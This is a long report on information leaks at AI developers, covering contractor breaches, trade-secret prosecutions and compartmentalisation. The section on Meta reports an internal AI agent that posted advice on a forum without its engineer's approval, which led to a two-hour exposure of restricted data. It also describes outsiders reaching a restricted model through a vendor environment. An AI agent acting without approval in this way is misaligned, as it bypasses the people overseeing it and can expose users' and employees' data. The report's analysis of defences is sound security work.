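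As chief executive, Amodei had an obvious motive to distance himself from an unpopular document, and outsiders cannot check what he had read. If his account is right, Anthropic could have made a better first statement in October, saying that its policy staff had written the draft at the request of some congressional offices and that its leadership had not approved the wording. That statement would have been embarrassing for a day or two, but the company would not have had to revise it. Instead, seven weeks passed between the endorsement and Amodei's explanation.

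*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described Anthropic as being on the defensive. On 30 November, Amodei published an essay with five principles for AI legislation, and a week later he said he would personally take part in state and federal lobbying. These statements might suggest, but do not establish, that the leak had pushed Anthropic towards a more public and demanding position.

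The leak may have contributed, but Anthropic had other reasons to act. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) connects the essay with the midterm elections, after which the Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January. Republican lawmakers had mostly followed President Trump in resisting AI regulation, while Democratic leaders had called for a bill, so a proposal that had seemed ambitious could look timid in the new Congress. Cimino's post also shows that Amodei's ideas about pacing AI development were public before Politico published anything.

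### Explanations other than candour

Confirming a leak quickly did not always limit criticism. OpenAI said nothing in public and later faced accusations of concealment, while Anthropic confirmed its exposed drafts at once and faced milder criticism. But Anthropic confirmed the leak of the bill just as quickly and still faced days of anger. The critics mostly objected to what Anthropic had written, and a franker first statement would not have changed that.

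The information also differed. Anthropic's drafts mainly revealed good news about a product, which the company would have announced eventually. OpenAI's forum contained technical details that OpenAI never meant to publish, and the bill contained political choices that many of Anthropic's usual allies disliked. These differences could account for most of the contrast in reactions, regardless of what the companies said.

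OpenAI could also choose whether to tell the public about the 2023 intrusion, because the intruder was the only outsider known to have read the forum. Anthropic lacked that choice in both of its cases, because journalists had the documents before the company made any statement. Confirming something a reporter can already prove takes much less candour than volunteering it, and these cases don't show what Anthropic would have done if a hacker had quietly read its messages. They are therefore a poor basis for ranking the two companies.

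By the last case, in October 2026, far more people were paying attention to AI regulation than during the first, in April 2023, so a leaked document could attract experienced critics within hours. If OpenAI had announced its breach at the time, the news might have caused little stir, or it might have caused more, since ChatGPT was only a few months old and customers were still deciding whether to trust it.

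What Anthropic claimed probably mattered more than how quickly it replied. In March it could check its settings before blaming them, and that explanation held up. It was less careful when it described thousands of files in one phrase and when it vouched for a long legal text that its chief executive says he had not read. Both claims later needed qualifying. This pattern is based on only a few statements, nearly all by one company, but it does not depend on guessing what the public would have done in other circumstances.

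The most serious difficulty is that leaks companies keep secret leave no public record. People know about the forum breach because somebody eventually told the Times. If other AI companies have had similar intrusions and kept them secret, those cases are missing from any comparison, and silence looks riskier than it is. To measure the effect of candour, researchers would need many leaks of the same kind, including ones that companies managed to hide.

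## Contractors and AI agents with inside access

After the leaks of OpenAI's forum and Anthropic's drafts, each company could examine its own systems before deciding what to say. A company whose information leaks from a contractor often can't do this, because the contractor holds the files and the access logs. AI developers depend on contractors for work ranging from billing to writing training examples. They also increasingly give internal access to AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision.

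### A misdirected customer file

VentureBeat's *Anthropic confirms it suffered a data leak* reports that a contractor accidentally sent a file about some of Anthropic's customers to someone outside the company. The file gave the customers' account names and showed that they had open balances at the end of 2023. It contained no bank details or conversations with Claude. Anthropic learned of the leak on 22 January 2024 and told the affected customers within days, but did not publish how many there were.

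Anthropic called the information non-sensitive, but a fraudster could use a list of customers with open balances to send convincing fake invoices. TechRadar's *Anthropic confirms it suffered a data leak* quotes the company's warning to customers about messages "appearing to come from Anthropic", including requests for payment or for changes to payment instructions. That warning was probably the most useful part of the response, because Anthropic could not be sure of recovering every copy of the list, and customers who expect fake invoices can check them before paying.

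### Scale AI's open documents

Companies that prepare training data learn a lot about their clients' research, because clients have to tell them what a model should learn before they can write suitable examples. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI, one of the largest of these companies, had left clients' documents in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open.

Sharing by link is convenient when a large, changing workforce needs the same instructions, because nobody has to create accounts for new workers or close them afterwards. But any worker who forwards the link gives away the document. Readers don't have to log in, so the owner can't later list who saw it.

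OpenAI stopped using Scale at about the same time, but the open documents do not explain the decision. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reported it before the story about the documents appeared. Meta had just bought a large stake in Scale, and a developer has good reason to leave a supplier that a rival partly owns, even if that supplier has never leaked anything.

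### The breach at Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers. In late March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in two versions of LiteLLM, the tool that an attacker used again in October. The code stole credentials from systems that installed those versions. People typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day, so the code could spread widely even though it was gone within hours of its discovery (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Mercor told its staff on 31 March that the attack had affected its systems and those of thousands of other organisations.

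Someone using the name of Lapsus$, a well-known extortion gang, then offered to sell what they said was Mercor's data: a database of more than 200 GB, nearly 1 TB of source code, and 3 TB of video and other material. Published samples appeared to include Slack messages and recordings of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer Nolan's specific questions about these claims. Allan Liska of the security firm Recorded Future saw nothing to connect the seller with the original gang, according to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026).

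Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI continued its projects with Mercor while it investigated whether its training data had leaked, and said the incident did not affect its users' data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic also investigated.

Meta's pause kept new material away from Mercor, whose systems might still have been unsafe, but it could not recover anything already stolen. Much of the cost fell on the contractors, who could not log hours on Meta projects and might have had no other work. Mercor did not tell them exactly why. A manager on one project said only that Mercor was "currently reassessing the project scope".

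The contractors' own data had leaked too. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports that Mercor faced at least seven class actions by 23 April, and lists biometric data and computer screenshots among the exposed material. Plaintiffs also accuse Mercor of monitoring contractors' computers and sharing the results with clients, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling*. Mercor "strongly" disputes the lawsuits' claims. Such monitoring can help a company catch a worker who copies confidential files, but screenshots of work on a secret project also create more copies of confidential material.

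On 25 June, about three months after the attack, Mercor announced that it had completed its investigation with help from outside experts. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to its contractors, offered free credit monitoring and wrongly called LiteLLM a "code scanning tool". The error is minor, but Mercor's clients had to rely on the same company for facts that were harder to check.

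Mercor seems to have survived the breach. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reports that the company lost Meta's business because of it. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were customers in July, and Mercor was in early talks with investors at twice its valuation of the previous October. Those clients may have judged that any supplier could have installed the same software, or they may have had few alternatives. Either way, the prospect of losing customers may motivate suppliers to improve their security less than one might expect.

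### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos

On 21 April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered the model powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks and had given it only to selected partners for defensive work. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group gained access on the day Anthropic announced the limited release, and Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration. The Next Web describes the group as members of a private Discord channel who collect information about unreleased AI models.

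One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, which gave the group part of the access it needed. According to Fortune (2026), summarising Bloomberg's report, the group then had to guess the model's location, using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had obtained from Mercor.

When the Mercor breach became public, WIRED wrote that it was unclear whether the data would help a competitor. If Bloomberg's account is right, within weeks a group of hobbyists had used the data to help find a restricted model. An investigator who considered only what a rival developer could learn from the stolen files would probably have overlooked details such as where Anthropic usually put its models. Anthropic could have changed that practice, but only if it knew Mercor had lost this information.

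Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that its core systems were affected. The wording suggests Anthropic learned of the problem from Bloomberg. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, records that Anthropic later reported revoking the access.

Nobody has reported that the group obtained the model's weights, so cutting off its access should have ended its use of the model. Mistral could not cut off access when an employee of one of its customers leaked a complete model. Bloomberg's source said that the group had not used Mythos for cybersecurity, and a group hoping to hear about more unreleased models would have reason to avoid attention. A criminal or a foreign intelligence service with the same access would have had little reason to demonstrate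 it to a journalist.

### Meta's internal agent

An agent can contribute to a leak without any outsider involved. The Information used internal messages and an incident report to reconstruct one such leak at Meta in March 2026. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent, similar to the open-source agent OpenClaw, to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.

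The employee who had asked the question followed the advice. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) reports that for almost two hours afterwards, engineers could access internal data about employees and users that they had no permission to see. Meta classed the incident as Sev 1, its second-highest severity level. A spokesperson said that nobody had mishandled user data, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that Meta found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. Meta could at least check its own logs, although outsiders cannot verify what it found.

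The incident was more complicated than reports of a "rogue" agent suggest. The agent posted an answer without permission, but the answer is not known to have contained confidential data. The exposure began when a person acted on it. A mistaken colleague could have given the same advice. An employee also told The Information that other security problems had made the incident worse. The engineer's approval would have helped only if he had noticed the mistake. A second check before anyone widened access to sensitive data might have been more reliable, because it would work regardless of where the bad advice came from.

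### Checking who receives an answer

An agent can also leak information directly if it has broader permissions than the person it is answering. Norris and colleagues describe a human resources agent that needs personnel records for its main job but also takes questions from employees in other departments. Many such systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a company's documents and gives the relevant passages to the model with the question. If the program searches with the agent's permissions, the answer may contain passages the person asking could not have opened. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf.

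The agent should therefore search with the permissions of the person asking. Documents that person isn't allowed to see then never reach the model, so they can't extract them with a clever question.

If the agent posts its answer on a forum, it has to consider what everyone who can read that forum is allowed to see, which can make the agent much less useful. Suppose an answer draws on 20 documents, each open to 95% of employees. If the restrictions are unrelated, only about 36% of employees (0.95^20) are allowed to read all 20. The agent would have to leave some documents out, reply privately, or post a vaguer answer. Permission checks also depend on the permissions being correct. A salary file that somebody accidentally opened to the whole company may go unnoticed for years, until employees have an agent that can find it in seconds.

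Norris and colleagues also recommend that a person check an agent's work before certain actions take effect or information is shared. If an agent writes 200 answers a day and each takes two minutes to review, reviewing them all takes six hours and 40 minutes. Like two-person approval for copying weights, this check works best when it is rare, so a company might require it only when an agent wants to use restricted documents, post to a large audience or change access permissions.

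### Controls on suppliers

A link that expires after a week would have limited how long each of Scale's documents stayed accessible, but workers on a project lasting months would have needed new links. Requiring each worker to log in is safer, because the supplier can revoke one person's access and see which documents that person opened. Managing these accounts takes more work as the workforce grows. One lawsuit over the Mercor breach covers more than 40,000 people, and a supplier of that size would have to open and close accounts constantly.

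An audit lets a client check such arrangements before sending anything confidential. But each audit takes the supplier's time, and if several clients want their own, the supplier will probably charge them. Audits also go out of date. One completed in February 2026 could not have found malicious code that TeamPCP planted in March.

An auditor could have checked how quickly Mercor installed new software. The malicious versions of LiteLLM were available only briefly, so a supplier that waited a week before installing each new version would probably have avoided them. Waiting would also delay urgent security fixes, so somebody would have to decide which updates to install immediately. An auditor can also ask which files the supplier keeps after a project ends. Deleting them is one of the few precautions that still help after an intruder gets in, although the supplier may want to keep them in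 case of a dispute about the quality of the work.

Contract terms can determine how soon a client hears about a breach, though they cannot prevent one. A client might require notice within 72 hours of a suspected breach, a list of the files at risk, and a copy of the investigators' findings. Early notices will often be incomplete or wrong, and a supplier that expects lawsuits will be reluctant to put much in writing. A supplier that has to report every suspicion may also send so many notices that clients ignore them. Contracts can also help preserve trade-secret protection. Norris and colleagues warn that a company may lose this protection if it puts secrets into an AI system without a nondisclosure agreement.

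### What a client cannot find out for itself

After a breach, the client can list what it sent to the supplier and check its own systems for unusual activity by the supplier's accounts, but it needs help to answer most other important questions.

| Question | Why the client can't answer it alone |
|---|---|
| When did the intruder get in? | The supplier holds the login records. |
| Which files did he open or copy? | The supplier holds the access logs, if it kept any. |
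| Had the supplier deleted old files? | Only a search of the supplier's systems, including its backups, can show this. |
| Did workers keep private copies? | The copies may be on workers' own computers, which even the supplier may not control. |
| Is the data offered for sale genuine and complete? | The client can recognise its own files in a sample but cannot see what the seller left out. |
| Who has the files now? | Even the supplier may never know. |

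The client should act before it has complete answers. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026) describes a lawsuit over an October breach at Fireworks AI, a supplier that held images of Uber drivers' licences. The driver who brought the suit had uploaded his licence to Uber, but he sued only Fireworks. According to his complaint, which contains allegations and not findings, Fireworks reported that an outsider had reached API keys and tokens tied to some customers' accounts. A customer who hears this can replace every key it gave Fireworks the same day, without knowing which ones the intruder took. Uber could not replace a driver's licence this way.

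A client can make leaks easier to trace by putting a small, unique detail, such as an invented project name, in each supplier's copy of a document. If that name later appears in files for sale, the client will know which supplier's copy leaked, but not whether an intruder or one of the supplier's own workers took it.

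## Employees who leave for a rival

When an employee copies files before leaving for a competitor, the company knows who took them, has the access logs and can sue, whereas a client whose supplier is breached may never learn who has its files. A judge can order the former employee to hand over their laptop and passwords, but can do much less about what they remember. California courts will not keep someone out of a new job simply because of what they know.

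### What trade-secret law covers

American companies that suspect a departing employee of taking secrets to a rival usually rely on the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal statute from 2016. Under the definition quoted in xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against a former engineer, a trade secret can be almost any "financial, business, scientific, technical, economic, or engineering information" that has economic value from being secret and that the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to protect. The owner does not have to register anything. xAI claims its model weights, training data, tuning methods and system prompts as trade secrets.

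A company that describes a method in a paper or a patent can no longer claim it as a secret. If someone else publishes the method without permission, the company can still sue that person, but once the method is common knowledge in the industry, the company generally cannot stop third parties from using it. The Act also lets rivals work out a secret through their own research or by taking apart a product they have bought.

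The Act forbids acquiring a secret by improper means, such as theft or breaking a promise of secrecy, even if the taker never does anything with it. It also forbids disclosing or using a secret acquired this way. A court can issue an injunction against actual or threatened misuse and award damages for the owner's loss or the taker's gain, plus a penalty of up to twice the damages if the taker acted wilfully and maliciously. In extraordinary cases, it can have officers seize property before the defendant knows about the suit. But an injunction cannot stop someone from taking a job, and any conditions it places on the job must be based on evidence of threatened misuse, not just on what the person knows. The Act also protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer to report a suspected crime.

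### xAI and Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and helped develop and train its Grok models. xAI alleges that on 25 July 2025 he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled and tried to hide that he had done so. That day he also received the last of about $7 million from selling xAI shares. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI due to start on 19 August.

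On his last day, 1 August, Li signed a certificate saying he had returned all of xAI's documents. xAI says it let him leave without further investigation because it believed him. It discovered the copying on 11 August, 17 days after it happened, in a routine review of logs from software meant to detect data leaving the company. xAI could have found out sooner by checking those logs on the day he resigned.

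xAI wrote to Li at once. By its account, he met its lawyers twice that week and admitted in a handwritten statement, with his own lawyer present, that he had taken files and hidden the fact. On 18 August he agreed to let investigators search his devices and accounts. xAI then found that it lacked the password to the most important account. It says that Li had changed this password on the day he received its letter and now claimed not to remember it. It sued ten days later. All of this is one side's account, and xAI had a reason to make the threat sound grave, since it wanted an injunction quickly.

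On 2 September, Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary restraining order, a short-term injunction that holds until the court can hear both sides properly. She signed the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), although its title still includes the word "Proposed".

| Subject | What the order required of Li |
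|---|---|
| Devices and online accounts | Give them up for no more than 14 days, so that examiners could find and delete xAI's files. He could get new ones if he moved nothing to them. |
| Passwords | Hand them over, and help xAI recover any he had forgotten. |
| Other copies | Return anything on paper, and list every place where he had kept confidential information. |
| Evidence | Delete and alter nothing. |
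| New employment | Take no role in generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed that all its information in his possession was gone. |
| Conversations | Until then, discuss generative AI with no competitor's staff, suppliers or customers. |

The employment condition was tied to the deletion of the files. Once xAI had confirmed the deletion, Li could have worked on the same subject at OpenAI with everything he remembered, though he still could not lawfully use xAI's secrets there. The condition was still a heavy burden, because a researcher in this field probably has many friends at competing companies and xAI decided when to give its confirmation. The 14-day limit and the order's expiry date gave him some protection if xAI delayed.

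Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that Li's lawyer accepted that the judge would issue an order, but feared that parts of it could make Li incriminate himself in a potential criminal case. The judge gave him until the next day to say which parts he would refuse on that ground. The risk of self-incrimination is an obstacle to containment because xAI most needed a full list of the places where Li had kept the files, and that list could also have helped a prosecutor.

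OpenAI withdrew its job offer after the order, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. The order was due to expire on 7 October 2025 unless the judge extended it. It is unclear whether she did, or how the case against Li stands now.

### Google and Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) says he began uploading confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* puts the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. The documents described Google's custom AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. He uploaded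 fewer than four documents a day on average, far too little data to trigger a limit on large transfers.

In June 2022 a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, from the US Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California.

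Google first caught him in December 2023, when he uploaded more files while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and did not intend to leave. On 8 December he signed a statement saying he had deleted every copy. Google discovered the earlier uploads around 29 December, after learning that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. This was about 19 months after the first upload.

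According to the US Attorney's Office, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December. He had already signed a statement assuring Google that he had none. If Google had searched his full upload history on 8 December, it could have acted before he made that copy. Li also signed a false statement, if xAI's account is right. A signed statement gives the company a stronger claim in court, but it doesn't replace checking the logs.

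Google collected Ding's work laptop on 4 January 2024, and the FBI searched his home on 6 January, a day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. According to The Wire China, prosecutors offered no evidence at trial that he had forwarded the secrets to anybody. This suggests that the FBI recovered the files before they spread, but it is hard to be sure, because Ding had been able to use his personal account for a year and a half, including several months in China.

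In January 2026 a jury convicted former Google engineer Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June, finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). Economic espionage also requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, and the evidence of Ding's interest in Chinese state customers came from months after the uploads. Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts on 20 August. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as saying that Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

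Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. It argued that Google had suffered no actual loss and that the judge himself had found that Ding never used the documents to build a product (MLex, 2026). Ding is appealing against his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

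The trial also tested what counts as "reasonable measures". According to the indictment, Google used guards, badges, two-factor logins, network monitoring and confidentiality agreements, and restricted the stolen secrets to employees whose work related to them. Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that the defence disputed this, arguing that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue, that some had no confidentiality notice, and that patents had already made some of the contents public. The jury convicted Ding anyway, so a company's measures can apparently be reasonable without being strict. But the verdict doesn't bind other courts, and future defendants could make the same argument against a company that opens its secrets to all its staff.

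If Ding had reached Beijing with the files, an American court could have done little to get them back. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions* notes that lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the people who benefit from a theft are abroad. Sanctions can make stolen information less profitable, though they don't recover it. The US government first used them against trade-secret theft in February 2026, and in October it sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

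### Knowledge in a person's head

Ding's lawyers described his copies as personal notes to help him remember his own work. That did not excuse the copying, but if he had relied on his memory, Google would have had no uploads to discover and the FBI no files to seize. An engineer who remembers that a certain training method failed may save his next employer months of work, and an examiner can't search for that memory, compare it with an original or delete it, as they could with a document on a laptop.

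Some employers try to solve this with a non-compete agreement, in which an employee promises not to work for a rival for a period after leaving. California voids nearly all such agreements. It also rejects the "inevitable disclosure" argument, that a new job is so similar to the old one that the employee is bound to use what he knows. Employers may be able to argue this elsewhere, since many jurisdictions accept it, according to Beck Reed Riden. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a California court reasoned that the doctrine would in effect turn employment agreements into non-competes. In *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), another held that possessing a secret without using it is not misappropriation.

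The doctrine has some merit. Even honest engineers cannot fully separate their own skills from their old employer's secrets, and they may use a secret without noticing. By the time the company can prove it, the damage is done. But the doctrine would keep people out of work for something they have not done, and it would most hurt experienced employees because they know the most. In California, the employer bears the risk that a former employee will use its secrets.

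xAI found out how much risk that is when it sued OpenAI as well. It pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, and alleged that two of them, Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had taken confidential material. Judge Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. The complaint, she wrote, "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI asked for a six-month pause to investigate, which OpenAI called an attempt to "bully" former employees. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge refused, because xAI should have investigated before suing. In June she dismissed the revised suit without another chance to amend it. Asking a new hire to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, she held, according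 to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

The restraining order against Li had weakened this second case. Because he never started work at OpenAI, xAI had no basis for claiming that OpenAI had used anything he took. This was still the right result for containment, since a company is better off keeping its files from a rival than winning damages after the rival has used them.

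If the suit had gone ahead, xAI would have had to prove that its secrets had been used, and even developers often cannot explain which ingredient gave a model a particular ability. Courts have accepted indirect evidence about other technologies. In one case, a rival's software had the same unusual bugs as the plaintiff's. In another, *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a new company demonstrated advanced self-driving abilities ten weeks after an employee had left WeRide, and an expert testified that nobody could have developed them independently in that time. Rapid progress is weaker evidence against an AI developer, because the whole industry is improving quickly.

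### The Thinking Machines departures

In January 2026, three members of the founding team of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up run by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, returned to OpenAI. Murati told staff that the company had dismissed one of them, chief technology officer Barret Zoph, for "unethical conduct", according to a report cited in Kahn and Goldman's *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI brings back three top researchers from Mira Murati's startup Thinking Machines* reports an unnamed source's allegation to WIRED that Zoph had passed confidential information to competitors.

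OpenAI gave a different account. Fidji Simo, its head of applications, wrote in a memo that Zoph had told Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving, and that Murati had fired him on Wednesday. Simo wrote of the reported ethical concerns, "We do not share these concerns." She also said that the hiring had been under way for several weeks.

If Simo's account of the timing is right, Zoph's dismissal looks at least partly like a reaction to the news that he might leave. A start-up that is losing its founders also has a motive to blame them. But Simo was defending someone OpenAI wanted to hire, and her memo did not say that OpenAI had investigated the allegation. The weeks of negotiation are consistent with either account. They gave Zoph an opportunity to reveal confidential information, but people often negotiate new jobs without doing so.

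The departures are poor evidence of a leak. Kahn and Goldman point to higher pay, better access to computing power and frustration over the start-up's product plans. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with its staff told them that the departures had more to do with money than anything else. Neither article says what information Zoph supposedly disclosed, or to whom, so the allegation remains unproven. Thinking Machines might be able to find a record of a document being transferred, but the only evidence of a conversation might be what the people involved remember.

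### How quickly rivals learn anyway

Companies lose much of their technical lead without any theft. In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), a study of 100 American firms, the economist Edwin Mansfield found that rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally had detailed information on how the new product or process worked within about a year. The information spread through people changing jobs, as well as through suppliers, customers, patents and informal talk between engineers.

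Those averages come from the industries of forty years ago, and AI developers may learn from each other faster or slower. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, which suggests a similar period. The gap is only a rough guide, because it also depends on computing power and data, and a developer can catch up by finding a different method.

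If a secret gives a company an advantage for about a year, a court has to act within weeks to preserve most of it. xAI got a court order 22 days after it discovered the copying. The jury convicted Ding 25 months after Google found his uploads, by which time rivals had probably caught up with some of what he took. The prosecution may deter other engineers, but the search of Ding's home eight days after Google's discovery kept the files from going to Beijing. The passage of time reduces the value of what an engineer remembers more than any court can. A company can take an engineer off its newest projects as soon as he gives notice, so that what he remembers is already going out of date when he starts his next job.

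## Compartments and leak searches inside OpenAI

OpenAI reportedly divides its projects into compartments to limit what each engineer learns. When information reaches the press anyway, the company reportedly uses a version of ChatGPT to search for the leaker. Nearly everything outsiders know about either practice comes from anonymous sources in press reports.

### Compartments and other controls

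In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing several unnamed people close to OpenAI, reported that the company had tightened its internal security. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) describes a system called "tenting", in which each project is a compartment and the company formally "reads in" the employees who may see its code and data. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had already used the system in 2024 for o1, a model codenamed Strawberry, which staff could discuss only with others who had access. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that the tents separate even senior staff from one another.

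Staff reportedly need a fingerprint scan to enter sensitive labs. Some systems have no connection to outside networks, and others cannot reach the internet without explicit approval, so a thief who gets a program onto them cannot simply send files out. OpenAI also vets its staff more closely, though the summaries do not describe the checks. The company told the Financial Times that it was investing in security and was not responding to a specific breach.

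The changes sped up after DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a rival model in January 2025 that it had allegedly trained on ChatGPT's answers. Compartments cannot prevent this kind of distillation, so DeepSeek's release may explain the timing of the new controls but not why OpenAI chose them.

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who joined OpenAI in May 2024 and left about a year later, described the secrecy under his own name in *Reflections on OpenAI*. He wrote that he could not tell anyone in detail what he was working on, and that the company had "a handful of slack workspaces with various permissions" and guarded its revenue figures more closely. He does not mention fingerprint scans or offline systems, so those claims still rest on the unnamed sources.

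In 2025 OpenAI dismissed some members of its insider risk team, which guards against leaks by staff, according to Zafar in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*. The company confirmed the dismissals and said it needed to reorganise because it faced a wider range of threats as it grew.

### The chance that a shared secret leaks

A compartment limits how many people know a secret, whereas two-person approval protects a file. As with the researchers who received LLaMA, if each of *n* people independently has a yearly chance *p* of leaking, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, a secret shared by 50 people has about a 40% chance of leaking within a year, and one shared by 500 has about a 99% chance. To keep the yearly chance below 10%, the company could tell at most ten people. If careful hiring reduced each person's chance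 to 0.1%, it could tell 105.

Halving a large group does little to reduce the chance of at least one leak. Going from 500 people to 250 lowers it only from 99% to 92%, although the expected number of leakers halves, from five to 2.5.

These figures assume that people decide independently whether to leak, but a round of dismissals or a dispute about safety can make a whole team more willing to talk. Suppose each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking in nine years out of ten and a 9.1% chance in the tenth, when the company is in turmoil. The average is still 1%, but the results are very different.

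| People who know | Yearly chance of a leak if each person's risk is always 1% | Average yearly chance if the risk jumps in one year out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 14% |
| 500 | 99% | 45% |

Shared causes therefore make a leak in any given year less likely than the simple formula suggests, but they also make leaks cluster. A company that has gone three years without a leak may have good controls, or it may just not have had a crisis.

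Differences between people have the opposite effect. If 49 of the 50 would never talk and the last has a 50% chance of doing so, the average is again 1%, but the secret has a 50% chance of leaking. Vetting would be very valuable here if it could identify that person. People may also behave differently in smaller groups. Someone in a compartment of five knows the company would have only four other suspects, which is a good reason to keep quiet.

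The 1% figure is only an illustration. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), Grimes tried to estimate the real chance from three exposed scandals. For each, he took the number of people involved and the years until exposure, and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by then.

| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated yearly chance per person |
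|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, a surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4 in a million |
| Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4 in a million |
| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI | 500 | 6 | 1 in 4,000 |

On these estimates, a secret shared by 500 people has a 0.2% to 11% chance of leaking in a year, far below 99%.

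Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes used only conspiracies that had been exposed. Leaving out the ones that stayed secret makes people look more likely to talk than they are. Hagen also objects that Grimes counted the whole staff of each institution, which makes people look less likely to talk. For PRISM, Grimes used the NSA's entire staff of 30,000. If only 300 of them knew about the program, the estimated chance that any one person talks rises a hundredfold, to about 1 in 2,400. Grimes acknowledged both problems and thought that his generous headcounts probably outweighed the bias in his sample. He could not check this, because nobody can count the conspiracies that stayed secret.

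In *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, written days after Grimes's paper appeared, Robbins called the headcounts guesswork and pointed out a calculus error in the treatment of groups that shrink over time. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) fixed the error, which had not affected his results for groups of constant size. The corrected formula still treats a yearly probability as a rate, so it never gives a secret more than a 63% chance of leaking in its first year, even if a million people share it.

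Grimes's estimates cannot be used to tell whether people leak independently, because his model assumes they do, as he states in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021). His cases also involved official wrongdoing, and the people who exposed it took serious risks. An engineer who mentions a training method to a friend at another company may not think of it as leaking. For that kind of gossip, 1% a year could easily be too low.

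### Searching for the source

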